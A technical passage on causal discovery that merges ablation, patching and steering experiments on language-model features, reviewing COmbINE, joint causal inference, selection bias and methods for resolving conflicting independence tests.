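A dictionary with more features than dimensions cannot make all of them perpendicular. Miller and colleagues cite Welch's lower bound on the overlaps. Applying it to a dictionary of 6,144 features for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small shows that the squared overlaps between a feature and all the others must add up to at least 6,144/768 − 1 = 7 on average. If they were spread evenly, each overlap would be about 0.03, and the autoencoder would discard many of the resulting shifts because it keeps only the strongest features. But overlaps are usually uneven, so some features will shift much more than others.

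Whether this breaks the assumption depends on what the researcher records. If they recompute the features after editing F, other features in the same layer will shift too, and COmbINE will need an arrow from F to each of them, even though features in the same layer cannot influence each other. If they keep the other features' original values, the edit is local by definition. But later parts of the network take the activations as input, not the list of features, so an arrow from F to L might exist only because F's direction overlaps with that of another feature that affects L.

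To reduce the problem, Miller and colleagues penalised overlap between the directions of an autoencoder with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They then inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model and fine-tuned the model around it. The penalty reduced the overlaps without a significant loss of accuracy on school mathematics problems. When the researchers swapped features that represent first names, the model became better at changing the name while still solving the problem. For example, when they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for the prefix "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman but still calculated the right number of pages. However, any causal graph would describe the fine-tuned model and might not hold for the original.

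Even a perfectly local edit can push activations outside their normal range. Guo and colleagues prove that data from normal runs generally cannot determine the effect of such an edit, because two networks could behave identically on all natural activations but respond differently outside that range. The results being merged could therefore conflict, with an arrow appearing in an ablation experiment but not in the normal data, even if neither result is a sampling error.

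In their experiments, natural correlations predicted the effects of ablation poorly. A linear model fitted to normal runs got the direction of the effect right in only 17–35% of cases, compared with 91–97% for a prediction based on the network's own gradients. For example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked first in a statistical analysis barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. The poor predictions could be because ablation moved activations outside their natural range, but also because the linear model used only the last token while the ablations edited features at every token but the first. Guo and colleagues found that steering edits lay almost entirely outside the span of the activations they observed, but they calculated this from groups of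 at most 11 prompts, and a larger sample would cover more of the space.

### Pooling the experiments

A method that compares experiments can learn from a constant ablation. *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2020) describes a general way to do this by adding a context variable that records which experiment each run came from, combining all the data into one table, and running an ordinary causal discovery algorithm on it.

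Suppose C is 0 in normal runs and 1 in runs where a researcher has set I to zero. I still varies in the combined table, although it is constant in the ablated half. If the values of N tend to differ between the two halves, the ablation must have affected N. The algorithm can also use the fact that nothing in the network influences C and that C shares no hidden cause with the network's variables. A researcher can guarantee both by assigning sentences to the two conditions at random.

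The missing variation in I no longer makes D and I falsely appear independent. D and I are independent given C only if they are independent both when C is 0 and when C is 1. They are dependent in the normal runs, so the algorithm keeps the edge between them. Mooij and colleagues point out that this fails if one tests the ablated runs separately, as COmbINE would.

The context variable also helps with side effects. Researchers don't need to specify in advance which variables an intervention targets, because the algorithm can learn this from the data. If editing F also shifts a neighbouring feature G, the graph can have arrows from C to both. Ablating one component at a time suits the method well, because Mooij and colleagues show that the algorithm doesn't need to infer how the context variables relate to each other in designs of this kind.

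Researchers still have to interpret the context variable carefully. Mooij and colleagues imagine giving half the plants in an experiment sugar dissolved in water every day and the other half nothing. A researcher who recorded only the sugar would overlook the water and wrongly conclude that sugar makes plants grow. Researchers can easily make a similar mistake with attention heads. The invented experiments treat a head's output as one number, but in GPT-2 small the output is 768 numbers added to a token's list, and a patch usually replaces all of them. The effect might come from a part of the output that the researcher did not intend to study.

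The method also does not cover data sets that leave some variables unrecorded, although researchers can usually avoid these when they study a network. *Joint Causal Inference on Observational and Experimental Datasets* (Magliacane, Claassen and Mooij, 2016) describes an early version that also excluded hard interventions, but the 2020 version allows them.

The more serious limitation is that zero ablation can mislead even a pooled analysis. Mooij and colleagues discuss a simple algorithm from 1997, Local Causal Discovery, which looks for three findings:

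1. C and I are dependent.
2. I and N are dependent.
3. C and N are independent given I.

It then infers that I influences N and that the two have no hidden common cause. Suppose instead that I does not influence N, but some earlier feature affects both. The first two findings will still hold, and so will the third if I is never exactly zero in a normal run. In that case, we can tell from the value of I whether the researcher ablated it, so C cannot vary once we condition on I and is trivially independent of N. The algorithm would then wrongly infer that I influences N.

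This doesn't contradict any theorem, because Mooij and colleagues' faithfulness assumption excludes variables that determine one another in this way. However, zero ablation would routinely violate that assumption. A randomised patch avoids the problem because the imposed values overlap with normal ones. In this example, one could also compare the distribution of N in normal and ablated runs. The distributions would be the same, which would show that I has no effect.

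### Hard interventions and hidden common causes

Zhou and colleagues also compare experiments, but they assume hard interventions with known targets. Their main example is the earlier chain D → I → N, in which an unrecorded feature affects both I and N, and the question is whether D also influences N directly.

We can put numbers on this example. Let U be the unrecorded feature, and let D and U be independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Suppose that

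I = D + U

N = I + U + noise.

In the alternative graph, D also directly affects N, so N = I + U + D/2 + noise. The covariance of D and N measures how much they vary together, and it is zero if they are independent.

| Covariance of D and N | Without D → N | With D → N |
|---|---|---|
| Normal runs | 1 | 1.5 |
| Normal runs, given I | −0.5 | −0.25 |
| Runs with I set to zero | 0 | 0.5 |

In normal runs, D and N are dependent in both graphs, whether or not we condition on I. The covariance given I is negative because, among runs with the same I, a high D implies a low U. When a researcher sets I to zero, D and N are dependent only if a direct arrow connects them.

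This test doesn't require I to vary, so it works with zero ablation. Steering would not work, because adding 1 to I in every run would leave the covariances the same as in normal runs.

Zhou and colleagues' algorithm adds a node for each pair of experiments, which plays the same role as the context variable C. It removes the edge between this node and N if N has the same distribution in both experiments given some set of conditioning variables. If the experiments differ only in that researchers set I in one of them, and no conditioning set removes the difference in N, the algorithm infers that I influences N. Setting I to a single value is enough for this inference. Another rule relies on dependence between I and N within the experiment that set I, so I must take a range of values there.

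Zhou and colleagues also measured how much hard interventions help. They generated random graphs with four variables and counted how many of the 34,752 possible graphs two experiments would fail to distinguish from the true one. The average was about 677 for hard interventions and 1,219 for soft ones, with standard errors of about a third of those values because only 30 graphs were tested. In tests on five-variable graphs, hard interventions helped most when there were many hidden common causes, which is likely in a study that records a few variables out of thousands. Even with hard interventions, hundreds of four-variable graphs would remain after two experiments, although the order of the layers would rule out many of them.

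### When some variables determine others

Apart from any deliberate randomness, such as dropout, a language model's activations depend only on its prompt, so the variation in the data comes entirely from the choice of prompts.

This can violate faithfulness. Suppose A takes the values −1, 0 and 1, and the network computes B = A² and then C = A + B. Changing B would change C, so the graph has an arrow B → C. But in runs where A is 1, B is always 1 and C is always 2. B and C are also constant for each of the other values of A, so they are independent given A, and COmbINE would remove the edge between them.

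A randomised patch would reveal the mistake. If a researcher sets B to values that don't depend on A, C will change with it. But COmbINE would then have one data set that rules out the edge and another that requires it, and no amount of extra data would resolve the conflict. (A test that detects only linear relationships would happen to keep the edge in the normal data, because B is not a linear function of A.)

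Magliacane and colleagues discuss a rule for predicting these extra independences. Normally, conditioning on a variable blocks a path only if the variable is on that path. Under the extended rule, the conditioning variables also block a path if they determine a non-collider on it or one of its ends. In the example, conditioning on A blocks the path B → C because A determines B, one of the path's ends.

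The rule requires knowing every case in which some variables determine another. For example, the terms of a sum determine the sum, but the sum and all but one of its terms also determine the remaining term. This matters for language models because a token's list of numbers is the sum of everything the layers have added to it. Mooij and colleagues later abandoned the rule because, even with complete knowledge of these cases, it can miss independences that deterministic relations can produce. When context variables are deterministically related, they instead combine them into one variable or leave out some of the experiments.

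The problem may be mild when researchers record only a few variables. Head I depends on much more than the single number D, and the rest of the sentence acts like noise. The problem gets worse as they record more variables, because a complete record of one layer determines everything in later layers. This is a reason not to condition on everything one can record. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos's default limit of five conditioning variables would help, though five variables can still determine a sixth. It is more reliable to use randomised patches to check edges where the recorded causes predict a variable almost perfectly.

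### Studying only the prompts that the model gets right

Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, to explain how it succeeds. As the earlier example of D and F showed, this selection can make two independent variables dependent. Two papers from 2025 show that the consequences also depend on whether researchers select the prompts before or after they intervene.

*When Selection Meets Intervention* (Dai et al., 2025) studies selection that happens before the intervention. In its hypothetical trial, blood glucose and hearing ability are independent, and both contribute to Alzheimer's disease. Each has a value between 1 and 2, and the trial admits only people whose values add up to at least 3, which makes the two variables dependent among the patients. When doctors then assign new glucose values at random, hearing ability does not change, and the dependence disappears.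 Standard algorithms would conclude from this that hearing ability influences blood glucose.

The same thing could happen with the model if a researcher keeps only the sentences it answers correctly and then patches F at random. D and F would be dependent in the normal runs but independent in the patched ones, so COmbINE would infer that either D influences F or the two have a hidden common cause. In a deterministic network, filtering by the model's answers is equivalent to choosing a different set of prompts. The hidden common cause is real for those prompts, but it comes from the researcher's filter and isn't evidence of how the network works.

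Dai and colleagues give another example in which no graph fits. Shrubs attract birds, and birds eat pests. An ecologist studies only fields with many pests and finds that shrubs and pests are independent given the number of birds. She then plants more shrubs in these fields, and shrubs and pests become dependent given the number of birds, as if the shrubs reduced pests directly.

The chain D → I → L, without N, shows why. Other features of the sentence also affect I and L. The researcher keeps only sentences with a high L, so if the other features did little to raise I, they probably did more to raise L. The researcher then patches D at random. Among runs with the same I, a low D means that the other features must have raised I, so they probably raised L less. D and L are therefore dependent given I, although D influences L only through I. The normal runs show no such dependence, so the two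 data sets contradict each other, and using more prompts does not resolve the contradiction.

The size of the problem depends on how many prompts the filter removes. GPT-2 small completed nearly all of Wang and colleagues' prompts correctly, so filtering would have changed little. In the newer study of the same task, filtering would have removed a fifth of the prompts.

Researchers might also filter runs after patching, for example by dropping those in which the patched model produces nonsense. *Characterization and Learning of Causal Graphs with Latent Confounders and Post-treatment Selection* compares this to gene studies that keep only the cells that pass a quality check after the intervention. The paper shows that such selection can look exactly like causation. If X and Y both affect which cases remain, intervening on X changes the distribution of Y among those cases but not the distribution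 of Y given X, just as it would if X influenced Y. One clue to selection is that intervening on Y also changes the distribution of X. The paper's algorithm, F-FCI, uses such differences to separate selection from causation where the data allow it.

A network researcher can usually avoid both problems by keeping every run and recording whether the answer was correct. Medical researchers can rarely do this, because they cannot study patients who never enrolled.

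### What each operation needs before merging

The remedies in this table are mostly inferences from the theory, since nobody appears to have tested them with COmbINE on a network.

| Operation or condition | Assumption met or broken | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero or mean ablation | Hard intervention, but the target does not vary | Skip tests that involve the target, or compare with normal runs |
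| Randomised patch | Meets the requirements for setting a variable | Record each imposed value; use a separate source for each variable |
| Patch from a matched prompt | The imposed value depends on the original prompt | Fix the template and choose the rest of the source independently |
| Path patch | Changes one connection, not a whole variable | Add the result to the formula as background knowledge |
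| Steering | Soft intervention | Use a method that allows soft interventions, or a randomised patch |
| Edit to one feature | May shift other features, so it may not be local | Reduce overlap between features, or pool the data and let the algorithm learn what the edit changed |
| Recorded variables determine another variable | Breaks faithfulness | Condition on fewer variables and check doubtful edges with randomised patches |
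| Only prompts with correct answers | Breaks the assumption of no selection | Keep all prompts and record whether each answer was correct |

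## Ranking conflicting findings by p-value

Even when every ablation and patch meets the assumptions of the proof, some independence tests will give the wrong answer by chance. A wrong answer can contradict a right one from another experiment, and COmbINE then has to drop one of them. It uses p-values to choose. These contradictions are sampling conflicts, which disappear with enough data. (Others remain however much data researchers collect, because an assumption is false.)

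### How one wrong test can leave no graph

COmbINE's formula joins the findings with "and", so a graph has to satisfy all of them. Suppose a fourth team repeats Experiment 1 on new sentences, recording D, I and N without intervening. The first team correctly found D and N independent given I, but the fourth team, by chance, finds them dependent in every test. D and N either have an inducing path between them or they don't, so no graph fits both experiments. The solver then cannot draw conclusions about any part of the graph, not even that F influences L, although neither of the conflicting findings involves F or L.

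The results of independence tests often conflict. Zhalama, Zhang and colleagues, in *SAT-Based Causal Discovery under Weaker Assumptions*, simulated data sets with six variables and 500 samples and ran every possible independence test on each. A graph that satisfied all the results existed in only 5% of 12,000 runs.

COmbINE will encounter fewer contradictions, because FCI stops testing a pair of variables once it has found them independent. But with fewer tests, some errors go unnoticed. *How PC-based Methods Err* (Faltenbacher, Wahl et al., 2025) gives the example of a chain X → Y → Z in which each variable is 0.2 times the previous one plus noise. The correlation between X and Z is only about 0.04. With 1,000 samples and COmbINE's default threshold of 0.1, a test would miss it about two times in three. The algorithm would then remove the edge between X and Z without conditioning on Y,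 and would wrongly conclude that Y is a collider. Its findings would not contradict each other, and the order of the layers in a network would not reveal the mistake either, since a hidden common cause of Y and Z would explain the findings equally well.

### From p-values to scores

COmbINE treats the findings as optional and requires only the definitions and the ban on cycles, so that conflicts don't leave it without a graph. It then needs a measure of confidence that applies to both present and absent edges.

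FCI removes the edge between two variables if any test finds them independent, so COmbINE uses the largest p-value for each pair. In Experiment 1, for example, the p-value for D and N might be tiny without conditioning and 0.64 given I, so COmbINE would use 0.64.

If two variables are independent, every p-value between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so the density is 1 throughout. If they are dependent, small p-values are more likely than large ones. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos represent this with a Beta(ξ, 1) distribution, whose density is ξp^(ξ−1) for some ξ between 0 and 1. The smaller ξ is, the more the p-values cluster near zero. If π₀ is the share of pairs that are truly independent, the density of all the p-values together is

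f(p) = π₀ + (1 − π₀) ξp^(ξ−1).

(The paper's text describes π₀ as the share that follows the Beta distribution, but in the formula it multiplies the uniform density. The preprint by Triantafillou and Tsamardinos also swaps the definitions of an edge and an absent edge and prints the two hypotheses identically. The journal version corrects these two slips.)

COmbINE pools the p-values from all the data sets to estimate π₀. Dependent pairs rarely produce p-values near 1, so COmbINE uses the number of p-values in that region to estimate how many pairs are independent. In three simulated examples with 14 variables, its estimates of π₀ ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. COmbINE then chooses the ξ that makes the observed p-values most likely.

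Bayes' rule now gives the odds that a pair is independent,

E₀(p) = π₀ / [(1 − π₀) ξp^(ξ−1)],

and the odds that it is dependent, E₁(p) = 1/E₀(p). The score is whichever of the two is larger. The preprint calls it the maximum MAP ratio, where MAP stands for "maximum a posteriori", and the journal version calls it the maximum posterior ratio.

With π₀ = 0.6 and ξ = 0.1, the odds of independence simplify to 15p^0.9:

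| Largest p-value | Finding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | Edge | 7 × 10¹⁶ |
| 0.0001 | Edge | 265 |
| 0.0038 | Edge | 10 |
| 0.049 | Undecided | 1 |
| 0.2 | No edge | 3.5 |
| 0.6373 | No edge | 10 |
| 1 | No edge | 15 |

An edge with a p-value of 0.0038 is thus as credible as an absence with a p-value of 0.6373. The score can also change FCI's result. At its default threshold, FCI would keep an edge with a p-value of 0.07, but the odds are 1.4 to 1 against that edge, so COmbINE treats it as absent. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos report that the change usually has little effect, because such findings are near the bottom of the ranking.

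They describe the score as "at best an approximation". The estimate of π₀ assumes that the p-values are independent, but FCI chooses its tests based on earlier results. The largest of several p-values is also not uniformly distributed, even when the variables are independent. For example, the largest of four independent uniform p-values averages 0.8.

### Accepting the most confident findings first

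COmbINE sorts the findings by score and goes through the list once, starting from the top. It accepts a finding if some graph fits both that finding and everything accepted so far, and otherwise discards it.

Suppose a fifth team also repeats Experiment 1 and gets the right answer:

| Team | Finding about D and N | Largest p-value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth | Dependent in every test (wrong) | 0.001 | 33 |
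| First | Independent given I (right) | 0.9 | 14 |
| Fifth | Independent given I (right) | 0.6 | 9 |

COmbINE accepts the fourth team's edge and then has to skip both correct findings. The agreement between two teams has no effect, because COmbINE compares findings one at a time and never adds up their scores.

The error also loses information about edge directions. COmbINE gives a finding about a collider or non-collider the same score as the absent edge between the two outer variables. In this example, both correct teams also found that I is not a collider between D and N. That finding depends on D and N having no edge between them, so COmbINE drops it too.

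### Why edges can outrank every absence

The score for an absence is highest when the p-value is 1, where it equals π₀ / [(1 − π₀)ξ], or 15 in the example. The score for an edge grows without bound as the p-value approaches zero, so in the example any edge with a p-value below about 0.0024 outranks every absence.

Findings of independence warrant less confidence than findings of dependence. In simulations by Hyttinen and colleagues with 300 to 900 samples, a Bayesian test never gave independence a probability above 0.9. They explain that an apparent independence might just be a very weak dependence.

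Researchers can usually run a network on far more than 900 inputs. The effect on the ranking described here is inferred from the formula, which Triantafillou and Tsamardinos tested on much smaller samples. As the sample grows, the p-values of dependent pairs fall, and COmbINE will fit a smaller ξ. If ξ falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the highest possible score for an absence rises from 15 to 150, and the p-value at which the score switches from an edge to an absence falls from 0.049 to 0.006. The fourth team's edge, with a p-value of 0.001, then scores only 6, while the two correct absences score about 135 and 90, so COmbINE would make the right choice.

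More data therefore protects against edges that arise by chance, but not against dependences that are real but very weak. A correlation of 0.01 accounts for one ten-thousandth of the variance. With 100,000 sentences, as many as Wang and colleagues used to measure GPT-2 small's accuracy, it would typically have a p-value of about 0.0016, which is low enough to outrank every absence if ξ is 0.1. If ξ is 0.01, about 170,000 sentences are enough. The highest score for an absence grows roughly in proportion to the sample size, but the score for a real dependence grows exponentially, so with enough data every real dependence will outrank every absence.

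This matters because a weak dependence does not always correspond to an edge in the true graph. Hyttinen and colleagues point out that conditioning on a noisy measurement of the middle variable in a chain can leave the ends dependent. The same can happen in a network if a researcher records head I's 768-number output as one number. Conditioning on that number will probably leave a weak dependence between D and N. With enough sentences, that dependence will have a tiny p-value, and the false edge between D and N will override any correct finding of no dependence that contradicts it.

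A Bayesian test is less sensitive than a p-value to tiny correlations in large samples, because it compares independence with a range of possible dependences, most of which fit a near-zero correlation poorly. Under a standard approximation that uses the Bayesian information criterion, a correlation of 0.01 in 100,000 sentences slightly favours independence, by about 2 to 1. With many more sentences, the Bayesian test would also favour dependence at the same correlation.

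Another option is to ignore dependences below a minimum size, since researchers only want arrows for influences large enough to matter. But this can create new errors. In the chain with a correlation of about 0.2 at each step, an algorithm with a minimum of 0.1 would keep both links but ignore the dependence between X and Z. It would then wrongly mark Y as a collider, and more data would not correct this error.

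### How the rule compared with Bayesian ranking and MaxSAT

Triantafillou and Tsamardinos compared their rule with three alternatives on simulated networks of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 variables. They ran each method 50 times at each size, with only 100 samples per data set so that errors would be common.

One alternative keeps the greedy rule but ranks findings by Bayesian probability, following a method by Claassen and Heskes. To score a finding about X and Y, it takes these two variables and the conditioning set with the largest p-value, for a total of at most five variables. It considers every acyclic graph over these variables and adds up the probabilities of those in which the finding holds.

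The other two alternatives replace the greedy rule with a MaxSAT solver, a program that satisfies as many optional statements as possible. One weights all findings equally, while the other weights each finding in proportion to the logarithm of its maximum MAP ratio.

| Method | Accuracy | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum MAP ratio, greedy | Higher precision overall; more solid edges | Under 1 second to score the findings at 50 variables |
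| Bayesian ranking, greedy | Slightly higher recall; better at 10 variables | About 150 seconds to score the findings at 50 variables |
| MaxSAT, equal weights | No clear gain at 10 variables | Finished 23 of 50 runs at 10 variables, none at larger sizes |
| MaxSAT, weighted | No clear gain at 10 variables | Finished 22 of 50 runs at 10 variables, none at larger sizes |

Precision is the share of solid edges that are correct, and recall is the share of true edges that the method recovers as solid. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos suggest that Bayesian ranking did better at 10 variables because there were too few p-values to estimate π₀ and ξ well. They stopped each MaxSAT run after 500 seconds, more than ten times as long as their own method's longest run.

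The results support the greedy rule as a fast method for small samples. They are weaker evidence against MaxSAT, because it finished runs at only one size, and the comparison leaves out more than half of the runs at that size, which may have been the harder ones. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos also set a minimum of 0.2 for the conditional correlations between linked variables, which a language model doesn't have, so the simulations don't show how the ranking handles weak dependences.

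### Minimising the total cost of the dropped findings

Hyttinen and colleagues proposed a more principled approach in 2014. They give each finding k a weight w(k) and search for the graph G that minimises

the sum of w(k) over all findings k that G contradicts.

They consider three ways to set the weights:

- Every finding has a weight of 1, so the best graph contradicts as few findings as possible.
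- Dependences have infinite weight and independences have a weight of 1. The best graph explains every dependence and, subject to that, as many independences as possible.
- The weight is log P − log(1 − P), where P is the probability that the finding is true, according to a Bayesian test.

Minimising the total cost with logarithmic weights gives the most probable consistent set of findings, if one treats the test results as independent pieces of evidence.

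In the example with D and N, we can use the logarithms of COmbINE's scores as weights. The wrong edge has a weight of 3.5, and the two correct absences have weights of 2.6 and 2.2. Dropping the edge loses less weight than dropping both absences, so the optimal solution is correct, unlike the greedy one. But adding up the weights still favors edges. With π₀ = 0.6 and ξ = 0.1, an edge with a p-value of 10⁻²⁰ has a weight of 38.7, while no absence can exceed 2.7. It would take 15 absences with weights close to that maximum to outweigh the edge.

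Giving dependences infinite weight makes this advantage absolute. Hyttinen and colleagues justify this weighting by noting that classical tests can reject independence but cannot establish it, and that dependences alone never contradict each other. Dependences never conflict in their setting because they allow cycles, but they can conflict in COmbINE, which requires an acyclic graph. If setting X changes Y in one experiment and setting Y changes X in another, no acyclic graph fits both results.

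Hyttinen and colleagues also use every possible test on the recorded variables. They criticise COmbINE for relying on FCI, which chooses its tests based on earlier results. COmbINE can therefore only resolve conflicts between the tests that FCI ran, which makes it unclear how accurate the final graph should be.

They tested their approach on 200 simulated models with six variables and 500 samples each. When they ruled out hidden common causes, their approach with logarithmic weights was roughly as accurate as a leading method that scores whole graphs. When they allowed hidden common causes, their approach was more accurate than FCI. In another test, on a four-variable graph, the output contained significantly fewer errors than the input test results.

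Finding an exact solution is slow. Problems with seven variables took up to half an hour, and many with eight took several hours. The search allowed cycles, which a network researcher could exclude, but MaxSAT also mostly failed at 10 variables on COmbINE's acyclic formula. An exact solution is therefore realistic for a handful of heads, but not for a shortlist of 50 features.

### Argumentation and correction sets

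Argumentation-based methods treat each test result as a claim they can withdraw if it conflicts with others. Causal ABA (2024) withdraws the weakest findings one at a time until a graph fits the rest. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with an exact search for the set of findings with the lowest total penalty for withdrawal, called an optimal correction set.

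They illustrate the difference with simulated data on education, race, occupation and income. An algorithm ran 14 tests, five of which gave wrong answers, including the two with the highest confidence. Causal ABA kept the nine strongest findings, seven of which were right, and got only one of the graph's three edges right. COmbINE's rule would continue past the first conflict and recover one more correct finding from the remaining five, but would produce the same graph. The correction set with the lowest total weight contained three findings, all wrong, and removing them gave a graph with all three edges correct and pointing in the right direction.

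However, a slight change in the weights could have reversed this choice. One of the withdrawn findings was that education and occupation are independent given income, which is false but had the highest possible confidence. Russo and colleagues calculate that keeping this finding would have raised the minimum penalty by only 1.5%.

Their weights also differ from COmbINE's in having the same maximum for the presence and absence of an edge, which matters for large samples. Confidence is 0.5 at the test's threshold and rises to 1 as the p-value approaches either 0 or 1. With this scale, the two correct teams would outweigh the fourth team even if its p-value were 10⁻²⁰. This would protect the graph from very weak dependences, but two small experiments that both missed a real effect could also outweigh a large experiment that clearly detected it.

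Russo and colleagues also prove that the withdrawal of any finding can be justified by a small set of findings that conflict with each other, in which it is the only one withdrawn. Users who disagree can require the algorithm to keep the finding and get the best solution that does so. Such explanations would be especially useful for a network because they would show which experiments are in dispute, and the researcher could rerun those on more sentences instead of relying on a ranking.

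In tests on eight types of network with five to eight variables, the new method kept 4–29% more correct findings than Causal ABA on seven types and made no difference on the eighth. Simpler algorithms that provide no explanations often recovered the graph more accurately, particularly on random networks. The new method also assumes no hidden common causes, so researchers would have to extend it before using it to merge partial experiments.

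### Drawing weaker conclusions from independence

Another way to reduce conflicts is to infer less from each finding. Under faithfulness, if X and Y are independent given some variables, those variables must block every path between X and Y. Zhalama and colleagues consider a weaker assumption, adjacency-faithfulness, under which the same finding shows only that there is no edge between X and Y.

Suppose D's effects on N through two other heads cancel, so that D and N look independent. Faithfulness then wrongly implies that D has no influence on N, which contradicts the evidence for each step along the two routes. The weaker assumption correctly implies only that there is no arrow D → N. Zhalama and colleagues mention back-up mechanisms, which language models also have, as a possible source of such cancellations. The weaker assumption would still fail if the effect of a direct arrow cancelled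 the effect of an indirect route.

In simulations, the share of runs in which some graph fitted all the test results rose from 5% under full faithfulness to 44% under the weaker assumption of adjacency-faithfulness, and to 66% under an even weaker set of assumptions. The remaining conflicts were also easier to resolve. With 10 variables and a one-hour time limit, the optimisation methods solved none of 100 problems when they assumed full faithfulness. When they assumed adjacency-faithfulness, they solved 95 if dependences had infinite weight and 63 if all findings had equal weight. However, full faithfulness with logarithmic weights was the most accurate combination overall on the smaller problems it could finish, and logarithmic weights worked less well with adjacency-faithfulness.

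When Zhalama and colleagues gave the algorithms perfect test results, the weaker assumptions led to exactly the same graphs as faithfulness. But they recorded all the variables together and had no hidden common causes. When partial experiments are merged, weaker assumptions can change the graph. In the earlier example with X, Y, Z and W, COmbINE inferred an edge between Y and Z by ruling out parallel routes from X to W. Under adjacency-faithfulness, each team's finding would show only that X and W have no direct edge, so parallel routes would be possible and the edge between Y and Z would be dashed instead of solid.

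Whether this is a loss depends on the network. When two heads in the same layer compute nearly the same thing, as in the earlier case, parallel routes are correct. A researcher could run COmbINE under both assumptions and treat any edge that is solid only under full faithfulness as a prediction to check.

### Reporting how much the graph leaves unexplained

Whichever method researchers use, the final graph may not show whether the algorithm dropped two findings or two hundred. Faltenbacher and colleagues recommend reporting this. Their coherency score is the share of tests that agree with the final graph, and they prove that resolving a conflict always leaves at least one test that disagrees. The score can also reveal problems when an algorithm reports no conflicts. On a standard data set about cars, the PC algorithm's graph had no visible conflicts but scored 0.917, so no acyclic graph without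 hidden common causes could explain all the tests.

The score can also help distinguish chance errors from false assumptions. Faltenbacher and colleagues suggest recalculating it on larger and larger parts of the data. If the assumptions hold, the score should approach 1. In their simulations with hidden common causes, which violate the PC algorithm's assumptions, it levelled off below 1.

For COmbINE, the equivalent would be the share of findings that it had to skip. A network researcher can easily add more sentences and see whether this share approaches zero. They would need to lower FCI's threshold as the sample grows, because a threshold of 0.1 rejects one true independence in ten, however large the sample. Faltenbacher and colleagues also warn that a score that has levelled off can be hard to distinguish from one that is still rising slowly.

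## Simulations and protein data: how well merging works where it has been tried

COmbINE's proof assumes perfect tests and unlimited computing time. To see how well the algorithm works without them, Triantafillou and Tsamardinos generated random causal graphs, simulated experiments on each, and compared COmbINE's output with the graph that produced the data.

### The simulated experiments

The default graph had 20 variables in a random order. Each variable had up to five direct causes, drawn at random from the variables before it, and its value was a weighted sum of theirs plus normally distributed noise. For each graph, COmbINE received five data sets of 1,000 samples. In each data set, up to three variables were left out and up to two others were set to random values.

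The simulated data meet COmbINE's assumptions by design. Its default test detects linear correlations, and all the relationships in these data are linear. The imposed values do not depend on anything else in the graph, as with a randomised patch. One acyclic mechanism produces all the data, and each variable is left unset in at least one data set. The simulations can therefore show how much harm comes from chance errors and limits on computation, but they cannot show whether a language model meets the other assumptions.

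### What precision and recall leave out

Triantafillou and Tsamardinos compared the solid edges in COmbINE's summary with the true graph, using precision and recall as in the previous section. Since even a perfect algorithm cannot recover every edge from partial experiments, the fairest standard would be the summary that COmbINE would produce with perfect tests and no limits, but this takes too long to compute for most problems with more than 15 variables. Precision and recall also ignore dashed edges. In the earlier example with X, Y, Z and W, suppose the true graph is the chain X–Y–Z–W. The best possible summary from those data has one solid edge, between Y and Z, and four dashed ones, so its precision is 100% but its recall is only a third. An algorithm that marked almost everything as dashed could have excellent precision and be useless, so they also report the share of dashed edges,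 and they score arrowheads and tails separately.

For graphs with 10 variables, they could compute the correct summary. The table gives the median number of edges of each kind, with five data sets of 1,000 samples:

| Status in the correct summary | COmbINE's output, up to 3 causes per variable | COmbINE's output, up to 5 causes per variable |
|---|---|---|
| Solid | 8 solid, 0 dashed, 1 absent | 9 solid, 0.5 dashed, 2.5 absent |
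| Dashed | 0 solid, 0 dashed, 0 absent | 1 solid, 0.5 dashed, 1.5 absent |
| Absent | 0 solid, 0 dashed, 31 absent | 1 solid, 1 dashed, 24 absent |

In the sparser graphs, COmbINE typically found eight of the nine edges that the data established and added no false ones. In the denser graphs, where about 40% of all pairs of variables had an edge, it missed roughly a quarter of the established edges. It also typically drew two solid edges by mistake, one between variables with no edge and one where the data didn't determine whether there was an edge.

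In the worst 5% of runs, COmbINE drew ten or more solid edges that should have been dashed. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos attribute this to the default maximum path length of three, which can force the solver to explain a dependence with an edge that may not exist. A solid edge in a dense graph is therefore weaker evidence than the theorem implies, even when every test result is correct.

### What improves the results

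COmbINE was less accurate on denser graphs, whatever their size. The number of variables mattered less, especially in sparse graphs, but adding variables to dense graphs reduced accuracy further.

Going from two data sets to eight increased recall and reduced the share of dashed edges, but hardly changed the precision of the solid edges. Increasing the sample size from 50 to 5,000 per data set mainly improved recall and determined the direction of more edges. Both findings are encouraging for research on neural networks, where it is easy to run more experiments and collect more samples.

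To study hidden common causes, Triantafillou and Tsamardinos generated graphs with 30 variables and removed three, six or nine of them from every data set. This made little difference overall, although recall was lower than when they removed none.

They also varied the maximum path length from one to five. With a maximum of one, COmbINE drew almost no dashed edges, because that limit rules out dependences that run through an unrecorded variable. With a maximum of two, it could determine more edge directions. Raising the maximum above three had no significant effect. When some tests are wrong, allowing longer paths can even make the results worse, because the solver can then fit the errors with complicated graphs. These results support a limit of three for random graphs of this kind, but not necessarily for a network in which influence passes through dozens of layers.

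### The proof and the 100-variable limit apply to different versions

Triantafillou and Tsamardinos compared COmbINE's speed with that of the 2013 SAT method by Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues. They gave both methods perfect test results and did not limit path length or the number of conditioning variables. They also tried a variant of the 2013 method that uses fewer tests, chosen in the same way as FCI's. The table shows median running times, with the number of runs out of 50 that finished:

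| Graphs | COmbINE | 2013 method | 2013 method, fewer tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 variables, up to 3 causes | 17 s (50) | 149 s (30) | 91 s (48) |
| 10 variables, up to 5 causes | 80 s (50) | 365 s (16) | 264 s (32) |
| 14 variables, up to 3 causes | 28 s (49) | – (0) | 451 s (4) |
| 14 variables, up to 5 causes | 272 s (43) | – (0) | – (0) |

The medians cover only the runs that finished, so they understate COmbINE's advantage. COmbINE is faster because it processes each path between two variables once per data set, while the 2013 method processes the same path again for every set of conditioning variables. That repetition may be necessary if the graph can have cycles.

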